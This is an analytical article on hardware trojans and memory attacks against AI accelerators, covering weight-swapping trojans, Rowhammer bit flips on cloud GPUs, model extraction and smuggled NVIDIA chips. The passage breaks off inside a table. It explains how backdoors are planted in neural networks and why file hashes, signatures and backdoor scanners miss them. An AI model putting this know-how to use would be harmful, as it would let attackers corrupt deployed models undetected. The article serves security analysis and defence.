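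In a 28-nanometre process, the full trojan takes up 2,161 square micrometres, or 0.00065% of a chip the size of Google's first TPU. Hu and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but an inspector who suspects the memory controller would only have to search that block, and the trojan takes up 0.24% of it. The researchers calculated the area from a circuit design and simulated the effects in software, so nobody has yet shown the complete attack working on a chip.

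Unlike a trojan key, this trojan could still work after the customer loads a different model, provided the new model is also an image classifier with a large final layer and the chip processes it one layer at a time. If the new model is a language model that receives only text, there is no picture for the trojan to find. Memory traffic would presumably also be more confusing on a cloud chip that switches between customers' models, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that.

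A trojan can count inferences instead of reading the input. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes trojans that swap the scores of two classes at every *N*-th inference, or permanently once the count reaches *N*. Such a trojan doesn't depend on the weights and should survive any update that keeps the classes in the same order. But the attacker has to know the count to predict which input the trojan will affect, which is hard when other people are using the chip.

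### How clouds get their chips

The main obstacle for a foundry with surplus chips is getting them into a cloud, which isn't a concern for a vendor whose memory controller is in every chip.

NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, from its accounts for the year to January 2026, distinguishes between direct customers and those who buy through them. Both groups include cloud providers and AI model makers. The direct customers also include distributors, server makers and system integrators, and the indirect ones include "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI), other businesses and public bodies. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of NVIDIA's revenue of $215.9 billion, or roughly $48 billion and $30 billion.

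Even the chips in large clouds may pass through several companies. NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Much of this revenue presumably comes from hardware that Taiwanese firms build into servers for other companies.

Smaller buyers account for a growing share of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, that revenue was $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The second group's share was 44%. A year earlier it was 31%, based on figures in NVIDIA's *Revenue by Market Platform*. These categories describe the kind of buyer, so they don't show how many chips go through resellers.

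A foundry would find it hard to get surplus chips into the largest clouds. In August 2026, NVIDIA listed CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among the companies running its newest systems, which come as complete racks. To put a surplus chip in one, the foundry would probably need help from a company that assembles or repairs the racks. A small firm that buys a single server or camera through a reseller is an easier target.

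Some cloud providers also design their own accelerators, such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. A provider that orders its own chips from a foundry has little reason to buy the same chips from anyone else, so the foundry would struggle to sell it surplus ones. The foundry could still alter the chips that the provider orders, and any design blocks bought from outside vendors could contain trojans. The provider may know in advance what kinds of model it will run, but an outside attacker usually won't.

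For cloud services, a trojan in a purchased block seems a more realistic threat than surplus chips with a trojan key. The trojan key is better suited to licensed models, provided the attacker can guess which model the buyer will choose.

### Corrupting a cloud model without a tampered chip

An attacker may be able to damage a model in the cloud without compromising the supply chain. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did this as ordinary users of a genuine graphics processor (GPU), using a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges in rows of cells. If a program accesses the same rows often enough, charge leaks from nearby cells and some of their bits flip.

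The attacker in this case is another customer who takes turns with the victim on the same GPU. The attacker looks for weak cells in their own share of the memory, then releases the memory that contains them so that the victim's model ends up there. Lin and colleagues spent about 30 hours testing each of four memory banks on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds rent out, and found only eight bits they could flip.

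One flipped bit can be enough because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format these models used, changing the top bit of a number's exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which outweighs everything else the next neuron receives. Lin and colleagues attacked five image classifiers with original accuracies of 57% to 80%. Two of the four bits they tried were in the right position, and flipping either one cut every classifier's accuracy to 0.12% or less. The other two affected a less important part of the number and did almost nothing.

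The attacker doesn't have to know the model. Lin and colleagues moved the victim's data by a random distance before each attempt, so the flip hit a different weight each time. With the better-placed bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the original accuracy on average. The attack also happens after the customer loads the model, so after an update the attacker only has to repeat it.

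However, the attack wrecks the model for everyone, which the owner is likely to notice quickly. It doesn't create a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular face appears. It also failed on two other GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. Customers must share memory for it to work, so it fails if the provider splits the memory between them or gives each one a whole GPU.

Error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, also stopped the attack but slowed machine learning by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reported the researchers' warning that attacks with more bit flips might overcome ECC.

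That happened the following year, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same type of GPU, compared with 16 in the original attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same small block of data. ECC detects two flips but can't repair them, so the GPU crashed about once an hour. Three flips can go undetected, and Lin and colleagues used such errors to take full control of the host computer with ECC turned on, although the attacker was the machine's only user in that test. NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026, according to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026).

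Lin and colleagues tried the newer attack on four workstation GPUs of one generation, and it worked on all of them. It caused no bit flips on the GPUs they tested that use high-bandwidth memory, as large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 do. Smaller clouds that rent out workstation cards are therefore probably more exposed. The researchers rented three of the four vulnerable GPUs from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn on ECC.

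## A trojan armed after the chip is sold

Warnecke and colleagues describe a trojan that leaves the factory with the circuitry to replace a few of a network's weights, but without the replacement values, so it doesn't have to be fitted to a network known in advance. Once the chip is in use and the attacker knows which model runs on it, someone loads the values through a hidden interface. Their running example is a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as "right of way" when the sign carries a certain pattern.

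### Access to the factory and access to the device

The attack has four stages, and different people could carry them out.

| Stage | What happens | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Someone adds the dormant trojan to the accelerator | The designer, a vendor of design blocks, someone who intercepts the design files, the foundry |
| Computing the backdoor | Someone obtains the model and works out which weights to change | Anyone who can extract the model from a device, or an insider at the company that deploys it |
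| Loading | Someone writes the new values into the trojan | A repair shop, a burglar, a hacker with remote access, an insider who sends out updates |
| Execution | The victim's device runs the unmodified model and meets the trigger | The victim, unknowingly, plus anyone who can put a sticker on a sign |

The attacker therefore needs access twice, once to the design or the factory and once to the finished device, perhaps years later. Warnecke and colleagues note that the people who alter the hardware and the people who build the backdoor need no detailed knowledge of each other's work. But whoever loads the values has to know that the interface exists, how to reach it and what format it accepts.

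A trojan that can be armed after the chip is sold makes firms late in the supply chain more dangerous than they first appear. A repair shop can't add a circuit to a finished chip, but it could arm one that is already there. An attacker can also put the trojan in every car of a model line and arm it in only a few. The chips in the other cars still produce correct outputs, so testing them doesn't reveal the trojan.

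Inserting the trojan may not be very hard for someone in the right position. Warnecke and colleagues used a commercial accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx, which distributes the design in encrypted form. They note that known attacks break this encryption, so an outsider could decrypt the files, alter them and encrypt them again. In *FINN-Tro*, the trojan is inserted while software generates the circuit for a network, and it went undetected through the rest of the design process.

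(A supplier that handles both the model and the chip, as in *HAMLOCK* and *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, doesn't need the later access.)

### Changing as few weights as possible

An accelerator usually can't hold a whole neural network. The one in the demonstration has about 1.1 megabytes of on-chip memory, and a separate processor feeds it weights and inputs piece by piece. The trojan has to store its replacement weights on the same chip, along with a record of where each one belongs. Ordinary retraining can change a large share of the network's weights, far too many to store there.

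Warnecke and colleagues therefore look for a small set of changes, δ, to the trained weights *W*. For a set of stop-sign pictures *x* and a trigger pattern *T*, they minimise the sum of

*L*(*F*(*x*; *W* + δ), stop) + *L*(*F*(*x* + *T*; *W* + δ), right of way) + λ‖δ‖

*F* and *L* are the network and the loss, as in the search for a trojan key. The first term keeps the network classifying ordinary stop signs correctly, and the second makes it misclassify those with the trigger. The last term penalises changes to the weights, and the attacker sets the strength of this penalty with λ.

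To keep the number of changes down, the attacker also alters only the final layer and uses a trigger pattern that strongly excites one neuron feeding into it, so the backdoor relies mostly on that neuron's connections. The attacker then applies the changes one at a time, largest first, and stops when the backdoor works often enough. The attacker doesn't need the original training data. The researchers used 30 photographs of stop signs that they took in their own city.

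The choice of penalty matters because accelerators quantize weights, meaning they store them with reduced precision. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the hardware divides this range into 255 equal steps. A weight of 0.5 is then 191 steps above the bottom. If the backdoor raises a single weight to 4, the range becomes −1 to 4, the steps get wider, and 0.5 is now 76 steps above the bottom. One large change therefore alters nearly every stored number, and the trojan would have to replace them all.

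When the researchers penalised the number of changes, a trigger covering 6.25% of the picture needed only two changes for a 90% success rate before quantization, but 43,739 stored values differed afterwards. Penalising the total size of the changes instead gave a backdoor with seven changes both before and after quantization. The best earlier method they compared it with needed 60.

A smaller trigger would be less conspicuous on a real sign, but it requires many more changes. When the trigger covered 1% of the picture, the number of changes rose from seven to 617. Network size affects the number less than trigger size does. In a face recogniser with over 10 million weights in its final layer, five changes were enough, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

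### Why checking the model finds nothing

An accelerator reads each batch of weights from its address in the device's main memory. The trojan compares this address with a short list. If the address matches, the trojan replaces selected 16-byte blocks of the batch with the attacker's weights as they enter the chip's internal buffer, and the accelerator then uses those weights in its multiplications.

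An owner might protect the model with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. Suppose the file has a weight of 0.12 and the trojan replaces it with 0.90 only inside the accelerator, where the owner normally can't read it. The file and the copy in main memory both still contain 0.12, so hashing either one wouldn't reveal the change.

Digital signatures have the same limitation, since they verify the model file and not the chip's arithmetic. Backdoor scanners also fail, because the model they examine has no backdoor. The owner could compare the chip's outputs with those of the same model running in software, as Warnecke and colleagues suggest, but the outputs would differ mainly on images that contain the trigger, which the owner doesn't know.

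They also suggest changing the order in which the processor sends weights to the accelerator. The trojan would then fail to find the weights it is meant to replace, though the owner still wouldn't know the trojan was there.

### The traffic-sign demonstration

Warnecke and colleagues built the trojan into Xilinx's Vitis AI accelerator and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit can be reconfigured by loading a file. The accelerator ran VGG-16, an image classifier they had trained on a public collection of German traffic signs.

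They recommend changing 30 weights as a compromise between effect and size. With these changes, the network misread 78.15% of the triggered stop signs as "right of way", while its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at around 94%. Quantization alone had already lowered the untampered network's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, so an owner would see nothing unusual in the remaining difference.

Adding more changes helped only a little. The success rate levelled off at about 83% once the trojan replaced 40 weights. The seven-change backdoor had reached 90% in software, but it did worse after quantization.

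The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles, so the network ran as fast as before. The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that figure matches their share of the roughly 43,700 values in the final layer. They are a much smaller share of the whole network, which has millions of weights.

These results are stronger than the trojan-key simulations in one respect, because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the network gives and usually gets it. They also come from a working accelerator, but the test pictures came from an existing dataset, with the trigger added to the image. A sticker on a real sign would appear at different angles and in different light.

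A car also sees the same sign many times as it approaches. If each picture had an independent 78% chance of being misread, the car would read the sign correctly at least once in ten pictures more than 90% of the time. Successive pictures look alike, so the true figure is probably lower, but one correct reading may be enough. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested other kinds of attack on commercial cars and found much lower success overall than academic work had suggested. It identifies one possible reason in the way these systems commonly remember signs. (Such a memory could also help the attacker, if the car remembers a wrong reading.)

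### The missing interface

The demonstration left out the hidden interface. Warnecke and colleagues used an FPGA, which can be reconfigured, so they loaded the replacement values by updating its configuration file. Most accelerators in cars and phones are fixed chips that can't be updated this way. A trojan in one of them would need its own circuitry to receive the values, which the 0.24% doesn't include. It would also need to store the values while the power is off, or the attacker would have to reload them at every start.

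On an FPGA, the attacker may not need access to the factory. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) points out that someone who exploits a flaw in a device's update mechanism could implant an entire FPGA trojan remotely. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could insert their trojan this way too. They argue that its design carries over easily to fixed chips, since Google's TPU has a similar architecture. That is plausible for the part that swaps weights, but their demonstration provides little evidence about how easily someone could arm a fixed chip in the field.

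An attacker may also have to arm the trojan more than once. It finds its targets by memory address, so an update that moved the weights would presumably disable it until someone loaded a new list of addresses. The backdoors in three networks did keep a high success rate after light retraining on 4,400 new pictures.

### The cost of reaching the device

Learning the model is often the easier part of the later access, because companies commonly ship the same model to every customer and the attacker can learn it from a different device. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone who extracts a model from one phone gains full knowledge of it on all the others. The paper proposes giving each user a slightly different version to stop attackers from reusing deceptive inputs, with an average success of 49%. This defense might also force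 a trojan's owner to extract the model from each target separately.

A car's computer is harder to break into than a phone app, but a small team can do it. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues broke into the fourth generation of Tesla's Autopilot computer by briefly lowering the supply voltage of its security processor. This made the processor accept software that Tesla hadn't signed. About one attempt in 206 succeeded, and at 33 attempts a second, a success took about six seconds on average. They measured this on a single chip, after removing some components from the board and connecting a cheap microcontroller.

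Tesla encrypts the network's weights and decrypts them only in protected memory inside the accelerator. The team says an attacker can extract the key for the weights, although the chip's root keys seem to be safe. In an earlier talk, described in CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the same team reported taking full control of an Autopilot computer with the same technique. According to the later slides, Tesla had added no new protection against it in the next generation.

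The attacker might even get the model without opening anything. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) presents a hardware trojan for wireless devices that hides the weights in ordinary radio transmissions. Someone nearby records the transmissions and gradually reconstructs the model. A foundry could in principle insert both trojans at the same time.

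Loading the values is harder because the attacker has to reach each chosen target. If that requires soldering, the attacker needs the car for hours or has to swap its computer for one prepared in advance. A remote connection or a corrupt software update would reach many cars with little effort per car, but it requires a second serious break-in, at the car maker or in its update system. Loading the values through a repair shop is less ambitious, but it works only if the victim happens to use that shop.

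### Easier attacks with the same access

Someone who can run programs on a device and knows the neural network it runs can often install a backdoor without an altered chip. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker with administrator rights. The attack program searches the device's memory for the first few bytes of the network's weights, then overwrites a small number of the weights. A few short patches were enough to install the desired behaviour in the models tested.

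This is simpler than planting a trojan in a factory years ahead, and it works on any ordinary computer. The patch leaves the stored file intact, so a hash of the file doesn't detect it either. But a hash of the weights in memory would, and the patch disappears when the program restarts. Encryption like Tesla's should also make the attack harder, because ordinary programs never have access to the decrypted weights. A trojan inside the accelerator could still replace the weights after decryption.

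An attacker without administrator rights might be able to use Rowhammer, the bit-flipping technique behind the attacks on cloud GPUs. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, used it on an Intel processor that shares its memory with a built-in graphics unit. They move the chosen weights to weak spots in the memory, then flip bits in them to plant a backdoor before the graphics unit starts work. Across three image classifiers, each at two levels of precision, the backdoor worked on an average of 88.9% of triggered inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs averaged 86.3%.

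The success rate is higher than the hardware trojan's, although the networks and tasks differ. But the attacker must map the weak spots in the target's memory in advance and pause the victim's program at two exact moments. On Linux, a program can normally pause another only if both run under the same user account or it has administrator rights, in which case it could simply overwrite the weights.

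The attacker has to map the memory because weak spots differ from chip to chip. *ROBBIN* (2026), whose method Wang and colleagues build on, criticises earlier backdoors of this type for assuming that an attacker can flip any desired bit. The published success of those backdoors typically came from one favourable result on one device. A hardware trojan is more predictable because every chip contains the same circuit.

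Some attacks on traffic-sign recognition need no access to the car. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes generated patterns that look like advertisements or graffiti to people but that cars detect as traffic signs. The patterns fooled the sign recognition of two commercial car brands 97% of the time. Unlike the trojan, which makes a car misread a real sign, they make it detect one that isn't there. For someone who just wants to cause a crash, a false stop sign on a fast road might work as well as the trojan.

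### Who would go to this trouble?

Warnecke and colleagues concede that their attacker needs significant capabilities, but argue that states and multinational corporations have them. They mention military and aerospace systems as likely targets. Their claim seems reasonable for each step separately. A state may have influence over a foundry or a chip designer, its intelligence services can break into devices, and a small team of researchers with physical access can extract a model.

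It is less clear that such an attacker would choose this method. A company that controls a car's updates could send out a backdoored model directly, and a spy with full control of the car's computer could probably interfere with its driving in other ways. The trojan's main advantage in these cases is concealment. Investigators who examine the car after a crash would find the correct software and model, and would have to suspect the chip itself to find the trojan.

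Concealment matters most when the owner checks everything else, as a military buyer might. But such an owner also restricts who can repair or update its equipment and seldom sells copies that an attacker could study. The attacker may have to capture one device to learn the model, then gain access to another still in service to load the backdoor.

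## When the seller loads the model: gray-market devices

An attacker needs access to a finished device to arm a trojan in it, and a gray-market seller already has that access. In the second route that Xu and colleagues list, the attacker installs a working model on a compromised accelerator and sells the device outside authorised channels, perhaps as a door camera that recognises faces as soon as the buyer plugs it in.

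The seller also avoids the main difficulty of the first route, where the attacker has to corrupt a chip before anyone has chosen its model. The seller picks the model and fits the trojan key to its exact weights. They can then test the finished camera on a few hundred faces before shipping it, and load a different key if the first one works badly.

### What the seller needs

- **Compromised chips.** These could be surplus chips from a foundry, activated with a trojan key, or diverted chips that already contain a hardware trojan. An ordinary diverted chip isn't enough, because its correct key sits in tamper-proof memory and the seller can't add gates to it.
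- **A copy of a model.** The attacker might own one, find a leaked one, download an openly released one, or imitate one by querying it.
- **A sales channel** whose customers don't ask many questions about where the goods came from.
- **A buyer worth attacking.**

An attacker who puts compromised devices on a gray market can't choose who buys them. Suppose 2% of the cameras on the market are compromised and the attacker wants to get into one particular firm, which buys five. The chance that the firm gets at least one compromised camera is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. An attacker who would accept any victim has better odds, but then has to find out who bought the cameras and whether their buildings are worth entering. A broker who deals directly with the chosen firm can send it a compromised camera.

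### Getting a copy of the model

An openly released model is the easiest to get because anyone can download its weights. If the owner keeps the weights secret, the attacker has to extract the model from a service or device that runs it.

*SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of these attacks, distinguishes exact extraction, which recovers the network's structure and weights, from approximate extraction, which produces a network that behaves similarly. An approximate copy is probably good enough for a seller, because someone who buys a door camera wants it to recognise faces and doesn't care whether its weights match those in another company's product.

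Attackers usually make an approximate copy by sending the target model many pictures, recording its answers, and training a new "student" network to reproduce them. The attacker seldom has the original training data, so the student may learn a skewed version of the task. Some defences can further distort what it learns.

An attacker can recover a small network's parameters exactly from its inputs and outputs. For example, a single neuron that computes max(0, 2*x* − 6) outputs 0 until *x* reaches 3, and then its output rises by 2 for every unit. Measuring the slope gives the attacker the 2, and finding the bend at *x* = 3 gives the 6, because the expression must equal 0 there. In a deep network, the bends from many neurons overlap. Potluri and Koushanfar say such attacks are usually limited to two or three layers.

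Access to the hardware makes it much easier to extract a model because the attacker can observe what happens between the layers, for example by measuring how much power the chip draws. Potluri and Koushanfar call attacks that use this access "many orders of magnitude more powerful" than queries alone. A seller could buy a competitor's camera and measure it for as long as necessary. However, 64% of the work they survey concerns hardware that does its calculations one after another, while most commercial accelerators do many at once. The published results may overstate how easy it is to extract a model from a modern accelerator.

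An attacker who has trained a student network knows all of its weights. Whether a foundry can find a trojan key without seeing the weights matters only when someone else supplies the model.

### Why not sell a backdoored model instead?

A seller who loads the model could put the backdoor in the model and leave the chip alone. This is the main objection to this route, and Xu and colleagues' assumptions make it stronger. Xu and colleagues rule out any change to the model because the attacker has no training data and may not be the one who loads the model.

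The first reason doesn't apply when the attacker is the seller. The second is weak, because someone who trained a student network already had training pictures and could have trained a backdoor into it at the same time. Someone who downloaded a finished model needs very little data to add one, since Warnecke and colleagues computed their traffic-sign backdoor from 30 photographs.

A backdoor in the weights would also work better than a trojan key. It can respond to a specific pair of sunglasses or, as Xu and colleagues note, to an image filter that people can't see, and it can make the network name a person the attacker chooses. A trojan key affects a whole class of inputs and gives the attacker almost no control over the wrong answer.

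Selling backdoored cameras requires much less than using a trojan key, which takes a dishonest foundry, a locked design and an oracle chip with a working scan chain. The seller only has to buy cameras and retrain a network. A seller of complete devices may not even need to modify the network, since the program that opens the door could contain a hidden exception for one face.

The objection seems decisive for a buyer who uses the device as it arrives. Altering the chip makes sense only if the buyer will check or replace what the seller installed.

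### When an altered chip still helps the attacker

The table compares a backdoor in the weights with a trojan key that the attacker fitted to the original, unmodified weights.

| What the buyer does | Backdoor in the weights | Trojan key in the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the device as delivered | Works | Works |
| Compares the file's hash with the publisher's | Exposed | Stays hidden |
| Runs a backdoor scanner on the file | May be exposed | Stays hidden |
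| Reinstalls the same weights from the publisher | Removed | Still works |
| Installs the publisher's next update | Removed | May still work after light retraining |
| Installs a different network | Removed | Probably useless |

Altering the chip has an advantage over altering the weights in the middle four rows, and three of those require a publisher the buyer trusts. If the seller loaded an unlicensed copy or a student network, the buyer has no official file to compare it with. The buyer may scan the model for backdoors but can check little else, so the seller might as well put the backdoor in the weights. But the publisher of an openly released model can post a hash that anyone can check the weights against. An altered chip is therefore most useful with the model that is easiest for an attacker to get.

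Buyers probably reinstall the weights more often than they check them. A company that buys a used server will often erase it routinely, which would remove a backdoored model even if nobody suspected one. The customer then loads their own model, as in the first route, and a trojan key works only if that happens to be the same network. The memory-controller trojan that Hu and colleagues designed would be more robust, since it can still work after a change of image classifier.

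Besides altering the weights or the chip, the attacker can install malicious firmware, which survives a change of model and costs far less than an altered chip. Altering the chip is the better choice only against a buyer who verifies or replaces the model, the operating system and the firmware but keeps the hardware. A buyer that careful might also ask where the chip came from, unless the gray market is their only source.

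### The trade in restricted NVIDIA chips

Some buyers can't get the chips they want through official channels. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and smuggling them has become a large business. In many smuggling cases, the first buyer gets the chips through a normal sale and then passes them on.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, falsely claiming to be the end user. It then had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The department alleges that at least $510 million of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The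 $2.5 billion total equals a little over 1% of NVIDIA's revenue for the year to January 2026, although the price of a server also covers other companies' parts.

Prosecutors expanded the case on 8 December 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds a new defendant and names Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator, as one of the customers behind the scheme. The department says the new defendant owns a company that develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, and that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). These are allegations, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

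In another case, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

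Some smuggling attempts fail early. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* concerns three people accused of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips for China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, according to NVIDIA, the would-be smugglers did not pass its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us".

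### What NVIDIA knows about where its chips go

NVIDIA maintained for years that smugglers weren't getting its most advanced chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave up that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

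Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said NVIDIA became suspicious of Megaspeed when, during a site visit, Megaspeed wouldn't let NVIDIA staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, a written version of the testimony, Huang (2026) concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also said that NVIDIA hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Both statements can be true, since a supplier may have no reason to suspect a buyer who presents convincing paperwork.

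The day before the hearing, the New York Times reported that nearly 400 servers with restricted NVIDIA chips had ended up at three Chinese companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive and her family. If each server held eight GPUs, as many do, that would be about 3,200 chips. Twenty-eight of the servers had Blackwell chips, according to the Straits Times, which carried the report as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The United States does not allow exports of Blackwell chips to China. Most of the other servers had H100s or H200s, and Washington has permitted sales of the H200 since December 2025.

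The reporters found the servers in loan filings with China's central bank, where the companies had pledged them as collateral and listed their serial numbers. The reporters then looked up those numbers on the websites of the two manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte. Super Micro said that it did no business with these companies, which is plausible if the machines passed through middlemen.

NVIDIA now has a system called Fleet Intelligence to help it locate its chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced plans to require overseas buyers to run location-tracking software. This requirement could make diversion harder, but a chip's location doesn't show whether anyone has altered it.

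### False labels and rebuilt boards

The serial numbers that led reporters to the servers are printed on removable stickers. In the Super Micro case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines they had already sent to China. They allegedly set some out for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could put them on the dummies and their boxes.

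The Houston investigation concerns valuable chips shipped under a false name, the reverse of the scheme that put real labels on worthless boxes. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that workers at several American warehouses removed NVIDIA's labels from genuine GPUs and replaced them with the name of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

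Chips also change hands one at a time. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the hardware news outlet *Gamers Nexus* spent weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan interviewing traders, users and repairers. The outlet values the trade at billions of dollars a year and describes a smuggler who drives around the western United States with a GPU testing rig in a Prius, and a buyer who strips graphics cards and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies.

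The same investigation found independent repair shops that salvage GPUs and other valuable parts from dead boards. Some build cards with more memory than any version NVIDIA sells. These shops aren't necessarily part of a smuggling operation, and many customers would welcome the extra memory.

When a shop rebuilds a card, tampering becomes harder to notice. Fresh solder and unfamiliar parts might alarm someone inspecting a new card, but they are normal on a rebuilt one. A card with extra memory may also need modified firmware, so the buyer can't treat an unofficial version as a warning sign. The shop could also substitute another GPU.

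A dishonest seller might substitute a weaker GPU to save money. Osborne (2026) warns in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. A buyer has a reasonable chance of catching this fraud because a weaker GPU runs slower or has less memory than it should. But a quick speed test won't catch a trojan that doesn't slow the chip down, such as the one by Warnecke and colleagues.

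### Has anyone sold a GPU with a trojan in it?

The Justice Department's accounts of the Super Micro and Houston cases describe false documents, false labels and dummy servers, all used to get working chips to paying customers. They contain no allegation that anyone altered a chip or installed a malicious model. A smuggler who is paid to deliver working chips has good reason not to tamper with them.

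This is only weak evidence that no such chip exists. Prosecutors were investigating illegal exports and had no obvious reason to examine the circuitry. Many of the chips are now in China, where American investigators can't easily inspect them, and the trojans described so far are designed to pass ordinary tests. The cases do show that an attacker with compromised accelerators could find buyers and that the manufacturer might not know where the chips went.

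Smuggled servers also fit the second route less well because their buyers are mostly companies that run data centres. These companies presumably install their own models, and would probably erase a preloaded one within a day. That makes them customers of the first kind, as described in the first route, even though they buy on the gray market.

These buyers could still be attractive targets. If some of them do work for the Chinese military, an intelligence service might pose as a broker and sell them altered hardware. The buyers could hardly ask NVIDIA to examine a suspicious chip. They are probably aware of the risk, since China's internet regulator has demanded answers about possible American backdoors in GPUs, as Gamers Nexus notes.

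### Could a foundry secretly make surplus GPUs?

The smuggled chips in these cases seem to be ones that NVIDIA designed, ordered and sold. Xu and colleagues' attack starts with chips that the designer never ordered, so these smuggling cases aren't evidence of overproduction.

For a leading-edge GPU, making the extra silicon may be easier than turning it into working accelerators. Suppose each wafer yields 60 good GPUs and the attacker wants 600. Ten additional wafers could plausibly go unnoticed in the records of a very large order, especially if the foundry reported them as damaged. But large data-centre GPUs also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and comes from other companies. The attacker would have to obtain several stacks of it for each chip, find a packaging line that could join the parts, and get boards and firmware that accept the result.

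Each step adds people who might notice and suppliers who keep their own records. Skilled workers at the repair shops can move a finished GPU from one board to another, but mounting a bare chip beside high-bandwidth memory is much harder. The foundry would also risk losing its biggest customers for a few hundred chips. A government could perhaps compel it to take that risk, but a government with that much influence could instead have the foundry alter the chips that NVIDIA did order, and those would reach buyers through normal channels.

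Someone who only wants GPUs to sell doesn't need a foundry's surplus. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are right, a company with false paperwork could order $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer. Chips that fail testing might be another source, if whoever is supposed to destroy them sells them instead. Neither source lets the seller use a trojan key unless the seller can activate the chips with a key they chose.

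That condition also assumes that the designer locked the chip. The MiG-V, on which Reimann and colleagues tested wrong keys, was the first commercially available processor with logic locking, so the technique is probably still rare. A GPU without a locking key can't have a trojan key either, so the attacker would have to add gates instead.

Overproduction is easier to imagine for the small accelerators in cameras and door readers. Many of them need only ordinary packaging and a few cheap parts, and older factories can make them. Their designers may be small firms that can't afford to audit a foundry. Customers also expect cameras and door readers to come with a model already installed, so the second route suits these products best. But the prosecutions all concern data-centre hardware, so they don't show how many unauthorised cameras and door readers are in use.

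## When a distributor or test facility loads the model

Someone who buys a door camera expects it to come with a model, and the company that installed the model is usually honest. In the third route that Xu and colleagues list, a distributor or test facility between the foundry and the user loads the model. Their two examples are a malicious test facility and "trojan-compromised devices sold to distributor". They don't specify whether this distributor knows about the attack, so it could be tampering with the devices itself or unknowingly passing on compromised chips.

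### Who holds the device and what they can do to it

| | Malicious test facility | Malicious distributor | Honest distributor with compromised chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Whole batches of chips, for hours or days, often before there is a buyer | Finished devices, for days or months, often with the buyer's name and address | Finished devices, for days or months |
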